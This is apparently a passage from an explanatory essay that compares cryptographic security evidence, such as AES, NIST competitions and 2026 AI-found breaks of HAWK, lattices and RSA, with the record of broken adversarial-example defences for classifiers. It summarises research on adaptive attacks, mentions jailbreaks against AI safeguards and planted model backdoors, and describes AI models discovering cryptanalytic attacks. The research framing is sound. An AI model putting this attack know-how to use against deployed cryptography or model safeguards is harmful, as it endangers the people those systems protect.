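Designers can prove that particular kinds of attack will fail. Differential attacks, for example, look for patterns in how a change to the message affects the ciphertext. Daemen and Rijmen proved that any such pattern, traced through four rounds of AES, holds with probability at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰. Even an attacker who encrypted every possible block would have only about 2¹²⁷ pairs with a given difference, so the chance that any of them followed the pattern would be about one in eight million. The proof traces one route through the cipher at a time and treats the rounds as independent. It doesn't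 cover other kinds of attack, and Carlini pointed out that someone could invent a cleverer variant tomorrow. Beyond these proofs, the case for AES is that the best people in the field have spent 25 years trying to break it and failed.

### Could a classifier earn trust this way?

The host, Nathan Labenz, had asked Carlini whether developers might evolve defences that work even though nobody can explain why. Carlini thought it "entirely possible" and gave AES as his example.

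This kind of trust is attractive for neural networks because a reduction needs an agreed hard problem, and we found none behind adversarial inputs in step two. The block-cipher approach needs only a design, people willing to attack it, and a designer willing to change it. Developers already build networks in much this way, and a network, like a cipher, is a long stack of simple operations.

Carlini was still sceptical, mainly because he thought a classifier has to be useful first and hard to attack second, whereas a cipher only has to be hard to attack. He overstated the contrast slightly, since a cipher also has to be fast, and NIST preferred Rijndael to Serpent, a slower finalist that it thought had a larger safety margin. But speed is a mild constraint. A cipher's designer can scramble the data in any way that the key can reverse, and can add rounds if the result looks weak, while a classifier's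 designer has to preserve the features that identify a cat, which extra scrambling destroys.

He also noted that a cipher's components are much simpler to analyse. He would prefer to know why a defence works, because one that nobody understands might later fail for unforeseen reasons, but he would take an unexplained defence that worked over having none. He warned that any two fields probably have more differences than similarities, and that AES shows only that the approach has worked at least once.

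Later in the interview Carlini compared a cipher's rounds to layers of detectors around a model, any one of which an attacker might get past. But Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, observe that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member. Sometimes it is weaker. One defence they tested combined adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial inputs, with a new way of encoding pixel values. Its designers reported 80 per cent accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30 per cent, well below the roughly 50 per cent that adversarial training achieves alone.

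### The classifier record up to 2020

Researchers spent years proposing defences for image classifiers and breaking one another's, though nobody organised a competition. Early on, Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs and got past all of them. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted that year by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They posted their results in February, before the conference met.

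"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) covered nine papers that claimed security against an attacker with white-box access and offered no mathematical proof. Six of the defences failed completely and one failed partly. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, performed as claimed.

Carlini's 2019 slides list 13 defences: seven broken, two correct and four out of scope. The 2018 paper includes only 12, the nine it tested and three it left out, two because they had proofs and one because it claimed only black-box security. Both sources give the same results for the nine defences tested and differ only in the number of others. "Broken" includes the partial failure, a defence that still classified 55 per cent of handwritten digits correctly under attack. "Correct" means that a defence's claim held up, but the claims were modest. Under attack, the two surviving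 defences classified 47 and 15 per cent of photographs correctly.

The seven defences failed for the same reason. Most attack programs alter an image step by step, using changes in the classifier's output to guide each step. Each defence disrupted that guidance, so the programs couldn't find the adversarial inputs that still existed. The designers wrongly concluded that there were none.

The defenders had put effort into testing their work. According to Carlini's slides, about half of the typical paper was evaluation. One team considered a stronger test but dismissed it as "computationally impossible" because its defence could randomise each image in so many ways. Athalye and colleagues found a way to take the randomness into account, and the defence's accuracy fell from 32.8 per cent to zero.

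Athalye and colleagues drew several lessons for testing a defence:

- Release the code and the trained model, so that others can test the claim.
- Use an *adaptive attack*, one designed with full knowledge of the finished defence, and design a new one if the defence changes.
- Count a photograph as safe only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each fool half the photographs, but different halves, robust accuracy is zero.
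- Be suspicious of odd results. An attacker who may change the image without limit should always succeed, so if the attack sometimes fails, the fault lies in the test.

They also advised against limiting the attacker's computing time. They argued that a model is no more robust if finding adversarial inputs takes ten seconds instead of one. This advice is compatible with computational robustness, since a cryptographer would also consider a factor of ten too small to matter.

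Researchers took the advice about adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked 13 recent defences from leading conferences, chosen to represent different ideas, and found that all 13 were weaker than claimed. Most were no better than an undefended model. All but one of the teams that designed the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

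Almost all of the 13 defences had survived adaptive attacks by their own designers, but Tramèr and colleagues broke every one. The designers' tests therefore did almost nothing to separate strong defences from weak ones, whereas the first round of NIST's process caught nearly two-thirds of the entries now known to be weak. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new tools, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. They blamed the method of testing, because designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single attack would have worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing could not be automated.

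### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Later work has found the same problems. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report that later analysis has shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. They also found the rest hard to test. A search of ten years of papers turned up 1,652 that might concern defences. Of these, 211 definitely did, came with public code, and differed enough from one another to be worth testing separately. The researchers spent a few hours on each and got the code from only 46 to run. Most of the failures came from outdated software and missing instructions, so they aren't evidence that the defences themselves are weak. But a defence is hard to attack if nobody can run it, so the fact that it hasn't been broken is very little evidence that it is secure.

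Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could make up for the shortage of expert attackers. In early 2025 the best agent broke 21 per cent of 51 real implementations of defences. Another broke 75 per cent of 24 simplified versions written for teaching, but only 13 per cent of the real ones. Agents have become far more capable since, so these figures are out of date, and the shortage may not protect weak defences for much longer.

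Standard test suites are the other way to save effort. AutoAttack, the set of attacks used for the benchmark scores in step five, lets anyone compare defences on equal terms. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) reports that AutoAttack seriously overestimates the robustness of one recent family of defences, because its criterion for a successful attack does not suit how those defences work. A fixed test gives designers a shared target, but a defence can pass it without being robust, even if nobody meant to cheat. Adaptive attacks avoid this problem, but they take expertise and must be designed afresh for each defence.

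*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026) reviews the record of defences and names two approaches that still hold up under adaptive evaluation: adversarial training and randomized smoothing. Adversarial training becomes harder to apply as models grow and protects poorly against kinds of change it was not trained on. The certificates from smoothing cover only very small changes, as step five showed. The review concludes that no defence satisfactorily combines scalability, proofs and practical robustness. Rando and colleagues report that some safeguards for language models also worked less well than their original evaluations indicated.

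### Comparing the two records

The ICLR study is the fairest comparison with NIST's process, because Athalye and colleagues took every accepted paper of a certain type instead of looking for weak ones. Seven of the nine defences failed, wholly or partly, within weeks of acceptance, while 21 of NIST's 69 entries failed in just over a year. The gap is large, though nine is a small sample. The ICLR papers had also passed expert review, whereas NIST had admitted every entry that was complete and met its formal requirements.

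Classifier defences have also had much less scrutiny than the number of papers suggests. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini put the literature on adversarial inputs at over nine thousand papers in ten years. He said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that, as of about a year earlier, papers he had co-authored had probably broken more image-classifier defences than everyone else's combined. He attributed this to enjoying the work and getting to it first. Most classifier defences have been attacked only by their own designers and, if they were noticed, perhaps by Carlini, whereas many independent teams have been attacking the single fixed design of AES since 1998.

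Part of the reason is what attackers stand to gain. In a competition, an entrant who breaks a rival's design removes a competitor. Bernstein co-authored attacks on four of the 21 entries that fell in the first round. In machine learning, according to Carlini and colleagues, researchers don't usually regard breaking one defence as a contribution, so published attacks tend to cover eight or more at once. So a weak defence may stand for years because breaking it is too easy to be worth a paper. In his talk, Carlini described a defence from a leading security conference. Its designers' own attack had made the model *more* accurate, a clear sign that the test was faulty. Changing one character of the code cut accuracy from 92 per cent to 5 per cent.

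Cryptographers also agree more closely on what counts as a break. NIST told entrants in advance how much work an attack must require, and any published method that needs less is a break. In 2011 researchers published a method that recovers a 128-bit AES key in about 2¹²⁶ steps, a quarter of the work of trying every key. AES stayed in use, but nobody disputed what the method had achieved. Claims about classifier defences cover different datasets, distances and kinds of attacker access, so even a successful attack may leave it unclear how one defence compares with another.

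After a break, cryptographers often repair the design. The designers of Picnic, an entry in NIST's process, produced a new version that avoided the attack, and NIST advanced that version. But repairs can introduce new weaknesses, and attackers broke revised versions of two other entries, qTESLA and MQDSS, with attacks that did not work on the originals. Over decades, though, cryptographers have learned from broken designs, and the designers of AES could prove that it resisted the kinds of attack that had troubled earlier ciphers.

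Research on classifier defences has been less cumulative. Cullen and colleagues describe a cycle in which each new defence counters a particular attack but offers little resistance to others, so an attacker needs only one route that the designer left open. In his 2019 keynote, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini argued that researchers should judge progress by how much they learn rather than how much robustness they gain. The breaks were useful by that measure, since each group of failures exposed a new way that tests could give misleading results. But he thought the field had learned less than he had hoped, and in his later talk he showed that the best benchmark scores had levelled off after 2020.

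Adversarial training has come closest to earning trust the way AES did. Its designers published it in full, it passed the 2018 re-examination that most of its rivals failed, and it had still not been broken in 2026, after years as the field's most obvious target. But the surviving claim is only that a network trained this way classifies many photographs correctly under attack, and an attacker can use the ones it gets wrong. Carlini said in the interview that 70 per cent accuracy means "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works".

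## Step seven: ask how the assumption could fail, and how fast

A design can survive years of attack and still contain a flaw that nobody has found, so its users want to know how it could fail and whether they would have time to react. Cryptographic breaks have a reputation for being sudden, and in one sense they are, because the flaw was there from the start and somebody finds it on a particular day. But the damage varies greatly, from attacks that longer keys can stop to attacks that work at any key length.

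### The knapsack and the sieve

In 1978, the year RSA appeared in a journal, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a rival public-key system based on the *knapsack problem*, which is to find the numbers on a given list that add up to a given total. The general problem is NP-complete, but some lists are easy. In the list 2, 3, 7, 15, each number is larger than all the earlier ones combined. Making 24 requires 15, because the others add up to only 12. The remaining 9 requires 7, which leaves 2.

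The receiver keeps an easy list of numbers secret and publishes a disguised version, made by multiplying each number by 17 and keeping the remainder on division by 31. The disguised list is 3, 20, 26, 7. A sender encrypts the bits 1011 by adding the first, third and fourth numbers, which gives 36. An eavesdropper has to solve the knapsack problem for the disguised list. The receiver multiplies 36 by 11 to cancel the 17, divides by 31 to get remainder 24, and solves the easy problem instead.

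Merkle offered $100 to anyone who could break the system. Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, broke it in 1982, after about four years of public scrutiny. His attack ran in polynomial time, so longer lists did not make the system safe. Merkle then offered $1,000 for a version that repeated the disguise, and in 1984 Ernest Brickell broke one with forty layers in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer. The general knapsack problem is still NP-complete. The mistake was to assume, without proof, that a disguised easy list is as hard as the worst lists.

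RSA has weakened mostly gradually, but factoring has also had at least one sudden advance. The best general method of the 1980s, the quadratic sieve, takes about exp(√(ln n × ln ln n)) steps if we ignore correction terms, or 2¹⁴⁶ for a 2048-bit modulus. The number field sieve, from 1990, cut that to 2¹¹⁷, a reduction by a factor of several hundred million. This did far less harm than Shamir's discovery because the new method still slows down steeply as keys grow, and a key of about 3,500 bits restores the original difficulty. Progress since then has come mostly from better software and hardware. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes two records, set 16 days apart, that came from such improvements.

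### Two breaks in 2022

Rainbow was a signature scheme from 2005 whose security depended on the difficulty of solving systems of quadratic equations. By 2022 it was one of three signature schemes in the final round of NIST's search for replacements for RSA. That February, Ward Beullens showed that he could recover the private key of the smallest version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop, even though general systems of quadratic equations are still hard to solve. Rainbow's users had some warning, since a paper he wrote in 2020 had already lowered estimates of its strength. Larger versions still took too much computation to break, but they were less attractive to use, and NIST did not choose Rainbow.

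SIKE is the entry from step six that was broken a few weeks after NIST advanced it to the fourth round. It let two parties agree on a key by using maps between elliptic curves, an idea from 2011. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The largest version, which the designers had meant to be far stronger, took about 21 hours. The general problem of finding a map between two curves still looks hard, but SIKE's users also had to publish extra information about their maps, which turned out to make the problem easy.

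Castryck and Decru's attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, fourteen years before anyone proposed the scheme. So years of scrutiny may be weaker evidence of a system's security than they seem if the people examining it don't know the relevant mathematics.

| System | Scrutiny before the break | Cost of the break | What failed | Do longer keys help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, 1982 | 4 years | polynomial time | the assumption that disguised lists are hard | no |
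| Rainbow, 2022 | 17 years | 53 hours on a laptop for the smallest version | the scheme, at its proposed sizes | yes, but they make it unattractive |
| SIKE, 2022 | 11 years | about an hour on one core for the smallest version | the assumption specific to the scheme | no |
| RSA, up to 2026 | 49 years | 30 GPU-years for an 896-bit key | short keys only | yes |

The reputation for sudden failure is therefore partly right. Each discovery came on a particular day, but only the knapsack system and SIKE became insecure at every key length. Neither attack broke the older, more general problem behind the scheme.

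### HAWK, after sixty hours of work

In 2026 AI models began to find such flaws themselves. HAWK is a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and its security depends on the difficulty of recognising when two lattices have the same shape. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reports that HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a NIST competition before the company's model Claude Mythos Preview improved the best known attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly helped the model organise its work.

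The number of steps needed to recover a private key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, fell from an estimated 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The expected running time is three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 cores (The Hacker News, 2026). Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key length would restore the intended security but would also remove much of the reason to prefer HAWK. Birch (2026) writes in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. The attack does not apply to lattice cryptography in general.

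As with SIKE, part of the answer had already been published. Other researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible, but they had not determined whether anyone could find such a symmetry.

Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers a key. A second result in the same report was much harder to check. Claude sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES, with seven of the usual ten rounds, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, so nobody can ever run it. Claude found the speedup in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct.

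Cryptographers study weakened ciphers partly to get early warning of a break. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) lists the best known attacks on AES with five, six and seven rounds as taking about 2¹⁶, 2⁴⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The sixth round multiplies the attacker's work by 2²⁴ and the seventh by 2⁶⁰, so it is hard to judge how close a real break is by counting rounds. But a sudden jump in the number of rounds attackers can break would at least be visible. LEA, a cipher for small devices, is still unbroken at its full 24 rounds, but Anthropic reports that in preliminary work Claude reduced the computation needed to break 13 rounds from 2⁸⁶ steps to less than an hour on a desktop computer.

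### What AI models can break

Fluri and colleagues, who include Carlini and Tramèr from step six, built their benchmark to measure this ability more generally. It has 191 tasks, most of them entries that NIST rejected in four competitions. The model gets the source code and must submit a program that wins a security game, such as forging a signature or recovering a key. The benchmark then runs the program again with fresh random numbers, so no human or AI judge has to decide whether the attack worked.

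Researchers had already published practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. Five models from mid-2026 each broke between 32 and 42 of these. The models could have reproduced some of the attacks from their training data, but Fluri and colleagues read the models' work and found that many of the attacks differed from the published ones. No practical attack was known for the other 142 schemes, and each model broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength. Some of these successes exploited vague specifications. Others came from new discoveries about a scheme's design. For example, two models independently found a way to recover the entire 128-bit key of an encryption scheme called SpoC. AI companies have released stronger models since.

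One model also found an error in the published security proof for KINDI, an encryption scheme. A guarantee can therefore fail even if its hardness assumption is true, because the reduction in step three may contain a mistake.

### A hypothesis falls in October

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem about logical formulas whose clauses have three variables each. Trying every assignment to n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that the worst-case running time of every algorithm grows exponentially, requiring at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c > 0. Progress over the next two decades was slow and consistent with the hypothesis. By 2011 the best algorithm took about 1.31ⁿ steps, and later work barely improved on that.

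On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm, found by its AI, that refutes the hypothesis because its exponent grows more slowly than n. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, reports that the algorithm came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human help. P versus NP remains open, because an algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still be far slower than polynomial time.

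This makes the slow progress in factoring less reassuring. For more than a decade, 3-SAT algorithms improved only in the third decimal place, and then what was known about the problem changed completely. RSA was unaffected, because factoring was already known from the number field sieve to take less than exponential time.

Other results did depend on exponential hardness, including Garg and colleagues' signed photographs in step three, which needed one-way functions that take exponential time to invert. Anyone can write the task of inverting a function as a 3-SAT formula with roughly as many variables as the function takes elementary steps to compute. If computing the function on an n-bit input takes a number of steps proportional to n, the new algorithm inverts it in less than exponential time, so functions this simple no longer qualify. If it takes n² steps, the formula has about n² variables,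 and solving it may take longer than trying every input. The construction can therefore still work with functions that take more steps to compute. We can work this out only because Garg and colleagues stated their assumption exactly.

### Short RSA keys in November

In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made it easier to forge signatures under 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys, as Kovacs reported. According to the Russian news site SecurityLab (2026), one forgery takes four billion requests, or 46 days at a thousand requests a second. The attacker is therefore the strong one from step one, who can ask for signatures before forging one.

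TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* describes a forgery technique that is practical at 1024 bits and also lowers the estimated security of 2048-bit and 4096-bit keys in some uses. This is an example of the risk described in step two, that someone might break RSA without factoring the modulus. But 1024-bit keys had long been a poor choice. NIST stopped allowing them for new signatures after 2013, giving their users more than a decade's notice, and by the estimate in step five, a large company could already afford to factor one.

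By the end of the month, the rumours had escalated to claims that someone had broken RSA-2048. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security was reviewing these claims. As of 6 December, no AI company or government agency had confirmed them.

### A "galactic" attack on lattices

The announcement that followed on 30 November concerned a different kind of cryptography. NIST's new standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on *structured* lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes them efficient. Unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind these standards. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown the algorithm to several cryptographers, who later joined the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new body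 of 21 experts.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that, when the number of structured components is fixed, the algorithm's running time grows as n to a power proportional to log n, where n is the size of each component. This makes the algorithm slower than a polynomial-time one but much faster than an exponential-time one. However, attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a scale CIRG calls "galactic". CIRG member Noah Stephens-Davidowitz told Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough*, that the attack would need something like a computer much larger than the observable universe.

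A new attack can be far faster than an older one for large n and still be much slower at the sizes used in practice. Suppose, using invented constants, that the older attack takes 2 to the power n/2 steps and the new one takes 2 to the power 16(log₂ n)². At n = 256, the size in the standards, the older attack needs 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one 2¹⁰²⁴. At n = 16,384, the older attack needs 2⁸¹⁹² steps and the new one only 2³¹³⁶. The standards never use such large sizes, because they increase security by adding components while keeping n at 256.

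No user has lost protection, but the result weakens a belief about how hard these problems are. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic now has somewhat less long-term confidence in the mathematics behind the two standards. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but does not know whether the improvements will bring it close to practical use. Stephens-Davidowitz said that the algorithm contains ideas cryptographers had not been aware of and have only begun to understand. CIRG also notes that researchers have used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in separate attacks on structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

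Anthropic found no better attack on *unstructured* lattices, which lack the repeating pattern, and some of its other results strengthened the case for relying on them. The lattice-based backdoors that a dishonest trainer could plant in step four rest on unstructured problems, so they are as hard to detect as before.

CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Such reports would improve the evidence considerably, because researchers seldom publish failed attacks.

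### Weaknesses without a name

On 2 December the NSA told the operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, pointed out that the NSA identified neither the companies nor the algorithms.

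The companies identified themselves three days later. Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not name any scheme, so their statement is not evidence that RSA-2048 or any other particular system is broken.

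Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, also said there was no immediate threat. But he confirmed the finding: "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Constantin, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, 6 December 2026).

We can't yet place this case in the table above because we don't know how long people had studied the affected schemes, what resources an attack requires, or whether longer keys would help. Investors also had to guess. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week while cybersecurity shares rose.

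### Would a classifier's owner notice?

A published cryptographic break usually refutes a stated claim. HAWK's designers expected an attack on the smallest version to take 2⁶⁴ steps, but it takes 2³⁸. Fluri and colleagues observe that one break defeats every system built on the same scheme at once and can also expose past messages. Anyone who knows which scheme their software uses can therefore tell when they have a problem. December's events are an exception, because users knew something had failed but could not check whether they used it. Even then, the few people who had the details could work out exactly which systems to replace.

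A new attack on a classifier may not refute any claim. Robust accuracy reflects only the attacks tried so far, so if a model scores 74 per cent under AutoAttack, that result remains true even if a stronger attack produces a much lower score. Similarly, a new jailbreak doesn't contradict a developer who never said that jailbreaks were impossible. But the designers of the seven defences that failed in 2018 had claimed security against white-box attackers and given figures, which Athalye and colleagues showed were wrong. Those failures resemble cryptographic breaks because they refuted definite claims.

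It is also harder to tell which other systems are vulnerable. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs may react differently to an altered one, whereas a weakness in a signature scheme affects every bank that uses it. Fenaux and colleagues' experiments in step one showed how much the result can depend on whether each model has defences. So an owner who reads about an attack on someone else's model has to test their own. But the owner has less reason to worry about the past. A spy who stored an encrypted message in 2020 can read it once someone breaks the cipher, but a new way to alter photographs doesn't change how a car's software read a stop sign last year.

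A defence's failure can be very sudden for its designers. The defence in step six that randomised its images lost all its accuracy as soon as someone designed the right attack. But anyone watching the field would have expected that result. The two re-examinations in step six covered 22 defences and found 20 of them weaker than claimed, so someone who knew nothing about any of them could have predicted failure every time and usually been right. Predicting in 2021 that SIKE would fail would have seemed much less reasonable, since it had survived a decade of study and the first two rounds of NIST's process.

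Adversarial training is the one classifier defence whose history looks like that of factoring. One network trained this way had 47 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in earlier tests, and 44 per cent under AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. An attack that cut the accuracy of such networks from 44 per cent to zero would be a surprise, and the closest thing in this field to the breaking of SIKE.

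## Step eight: plan for the failure

Cryptographers expect some of their assumptions to turn out false, and they plan in advance to limit the damage. Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that cryptography "is designed around the possibility of its own obsolescence". The weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 forced users of cryptography to carry out those plans.

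### Replacing an algorithm

When a web browser connects to a server, it sends a list of the algorithms it supports, and the server picks one. If someone breaks an algorithm, software updates can remove it from both sides' lists without changing the rest of the system. Engineers call this ability *crypto-agility*.

Removing the old algorithm matters as much as adding a new one. In 2015 researchers found that many servers still accepted 512-bit RSA keys, a leftover from US export rules of the 1990s, and that attackers could make some browsers use them. Factoring such a key cost about $100 in rented computing.

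Some equipment can't receive updates. Otto (*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of US national security systems to list every public-key algorithm they use and identify which devices they can't patch. Hurst (*Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, 2026) points out that such operators may have to keep equipment running for decades. Eight large technology companies backed a faster move to NIST's new standards in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The dates below come from Otto, from Anthropic and OpenAI, and, for Chrome, from Mattke (*AI Didn't Break Post-Quantum Crypto. The NSA Is Worried About Something Else*, 2026).

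| Who | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | new purchases use quantum-resistant algorithms | from 1 January 2027 |
| Google's Chrome browser | stops trusting P-256 keys of certificate authorities, which vouch for websites | 15 March 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | finish moving their own systems, critical ones earlier | first half of 2027 |
| Google | finishes moving its own systems | 2029 |
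| US federal agencies | finish the transition | 2030, previously 2035 |

Anthropic and OpenAI had previously expected to finish several years from now.

P-256 is a widely used elliptic curve, and elliptic curves are the main alternative to RSA in today's public-key cryptography. No company or agency has said P-256 is weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", because the NSA asked operators to look for curves other than two larger ones. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified the larger curves, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, heard from a source he trusts that P-256 was broken, but he didn't know the details, and "broken" may mean only that it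 is weaker than expected. As Hurst says, operators can start moving without knowing who is right, provided they can change algorithms again later without an outage.

Rushing the migration is also risky, because it costs more and can take important systems down. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) fears a repeat of the Y2K upgrades, but without the years of planning and testing. NIST (2026) asked organisations to act with "both urgency and care" and to start with their high-risk systems.

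### Hybrids

Schneier was surprised that the NSA wanted everyone to move quickly to post-quantum algorithms. These algorithms are fairly new and cryptographers have studied them less than the old ones, so AI models might find more flaws in them.

Users can avoid relying entirely on either kind by using a *hybrid*, which combines two key exchanges that depend on different assumptions. *RFC 9954*, an internet standards document from the RFC Editor, describes the aim as a session key that stays secret as long as at least one of the two exchanges remains unbroken.

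Suppose an elliptic-curve exchange gives two parties the secret bits 1011, and ML-KEM, NIST's lattice-based standard, gives them 0110. They combine the two by writing 1 wherever the bits differ and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1101. An attacker who has broken only ML-KEM knows 0110, but the other secret has sixteen equally likely values, each producing a different combined key, so the attacker has learned nothing about the key. The same is true if only the elliptic curve is broken. Real protocols use longer secrets and feed both into a hash function, along with a record of the messages, to stop attackers from tampering with the exchange.

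In the most common hybrid, the browser sends 1,184 bytes for ML-KEM and 32 for the elliptic-curve scheme X25519, so the protection of a second assumption adds less than 3 per cent to the message. A receiver can also require two valid signatures from different schemes.

A hybrid has already protected real users' traffic when one of its schemes was broken. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare encrypted some users' traffic with SIKE, which researchers broke three years later using a single processor core. The companies had used SIKE together with X25519, so the break didn't let anyone read traffic they had recorded.

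However, X25519 is one of the 256-bit curves that Valsorda suspects. If he is right and the weakness ever becomes practical to exploit, someone who kept those recordings could remove both layers. This could happen even if the two assumptions fail at different times, as long as both fail while the secret still matters.

### A choice of hard problems

A hybrid also needs two problems that are hard for different reasons, but NIST's two main post-quantum standards both rely on structured lattices. In its November assessment, CIRG, the expert group that reviewed Anthropic's lattice results, strongly recommended standardising more public-key systems based on diverse designs, "even at some cost in efficiency".

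A backup can require much larger signatures and keys. The smallest version of ML-DSA, the lattice-based signature standard, has signatures of 2,420 bytes, while an elliptic-curve signature can take 64. SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, relies only on hash functions, whose security cryptographers understand better, but its shortest signatures take 7,856 bytes. For key exchange, FrodoKEM avoids the repeating pattern in structured lattices, but its smallest public key is twelve times as long as ML-KEM's. In 2025 NIST chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM.

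CIRG still advised users not to wait for more choices, because the systems they would keep using in the meantime can be broken with far smaller quantum computers than the new lattice attack requires. It recommended the highest security level that each application can support. For ML-KEM, that means a public key of 1,568 bytes instead of 800. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) likewise calls for key sizes with a safety margin in case AI improves the attacks.

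### Whom to tell, and when

Someone who finds a bug in a program usually tells its maker privately and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days. This works because the maker can fix the bug and send out an update. But nobody can fix a weakness in the mathematics of a key exchange, and replacing the key exchange everywhere takes years.

Anthropic could publish its lattice results after a short review because they put no user at risk. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government on what to disclose about the weaknesses in deployed cryptography, and when to disclose it.

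Goldwasser, who co-founded the encryption company Duality Technologies, supports delaying publication of the details of dangerous discoveries while defenders prepare. She objects to slowing the research itself, because adversaries could make the same discoveries. Schneier links to a report that OpenAI has told its AI researchers to stop working on cryptography. He expects this to help for only a few months, until open-source models catch up.

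Secrecy also hurts defenders. Soghoian writes that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details have had to promise not to share them, and that NIST named no affected algorithm. Engineers therefore have to rely on hints and rumours to plan a migration, and some will replace the wrong things first.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening the safeguards that keep their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards have to withstand jailbreaks, so the time available for the migration now depends partly on how well AI models resist adversarial inputs.

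### What can a classifier's owner switch to?

If RSA is broken, its users can switch to cryptography based on lattices or hash functions. Switching to another model is the closest a classifier's owner can come to this, because step two found no agreed hard problem protecting the classifier, let alone a second one to switch to.

A system might label a photograph only when two models agree, much as a receiver might require two signatures. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, a photograph altered to fool the first would fool the second only about as often as an ordinary photograph does, perhaps 5 per cent of the time. But Fenaux and colleagues' experiments in step one showed that a photograph that fools one undefended model usually fools other undefended models too. The system can still catch the attack if the two models give different wrong labels, and attacks transfer less often between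 a defended model and an undefended one. However, an attacker who has both models can design photographs to fool both at once, and step six showed that combining defences usually adds little.

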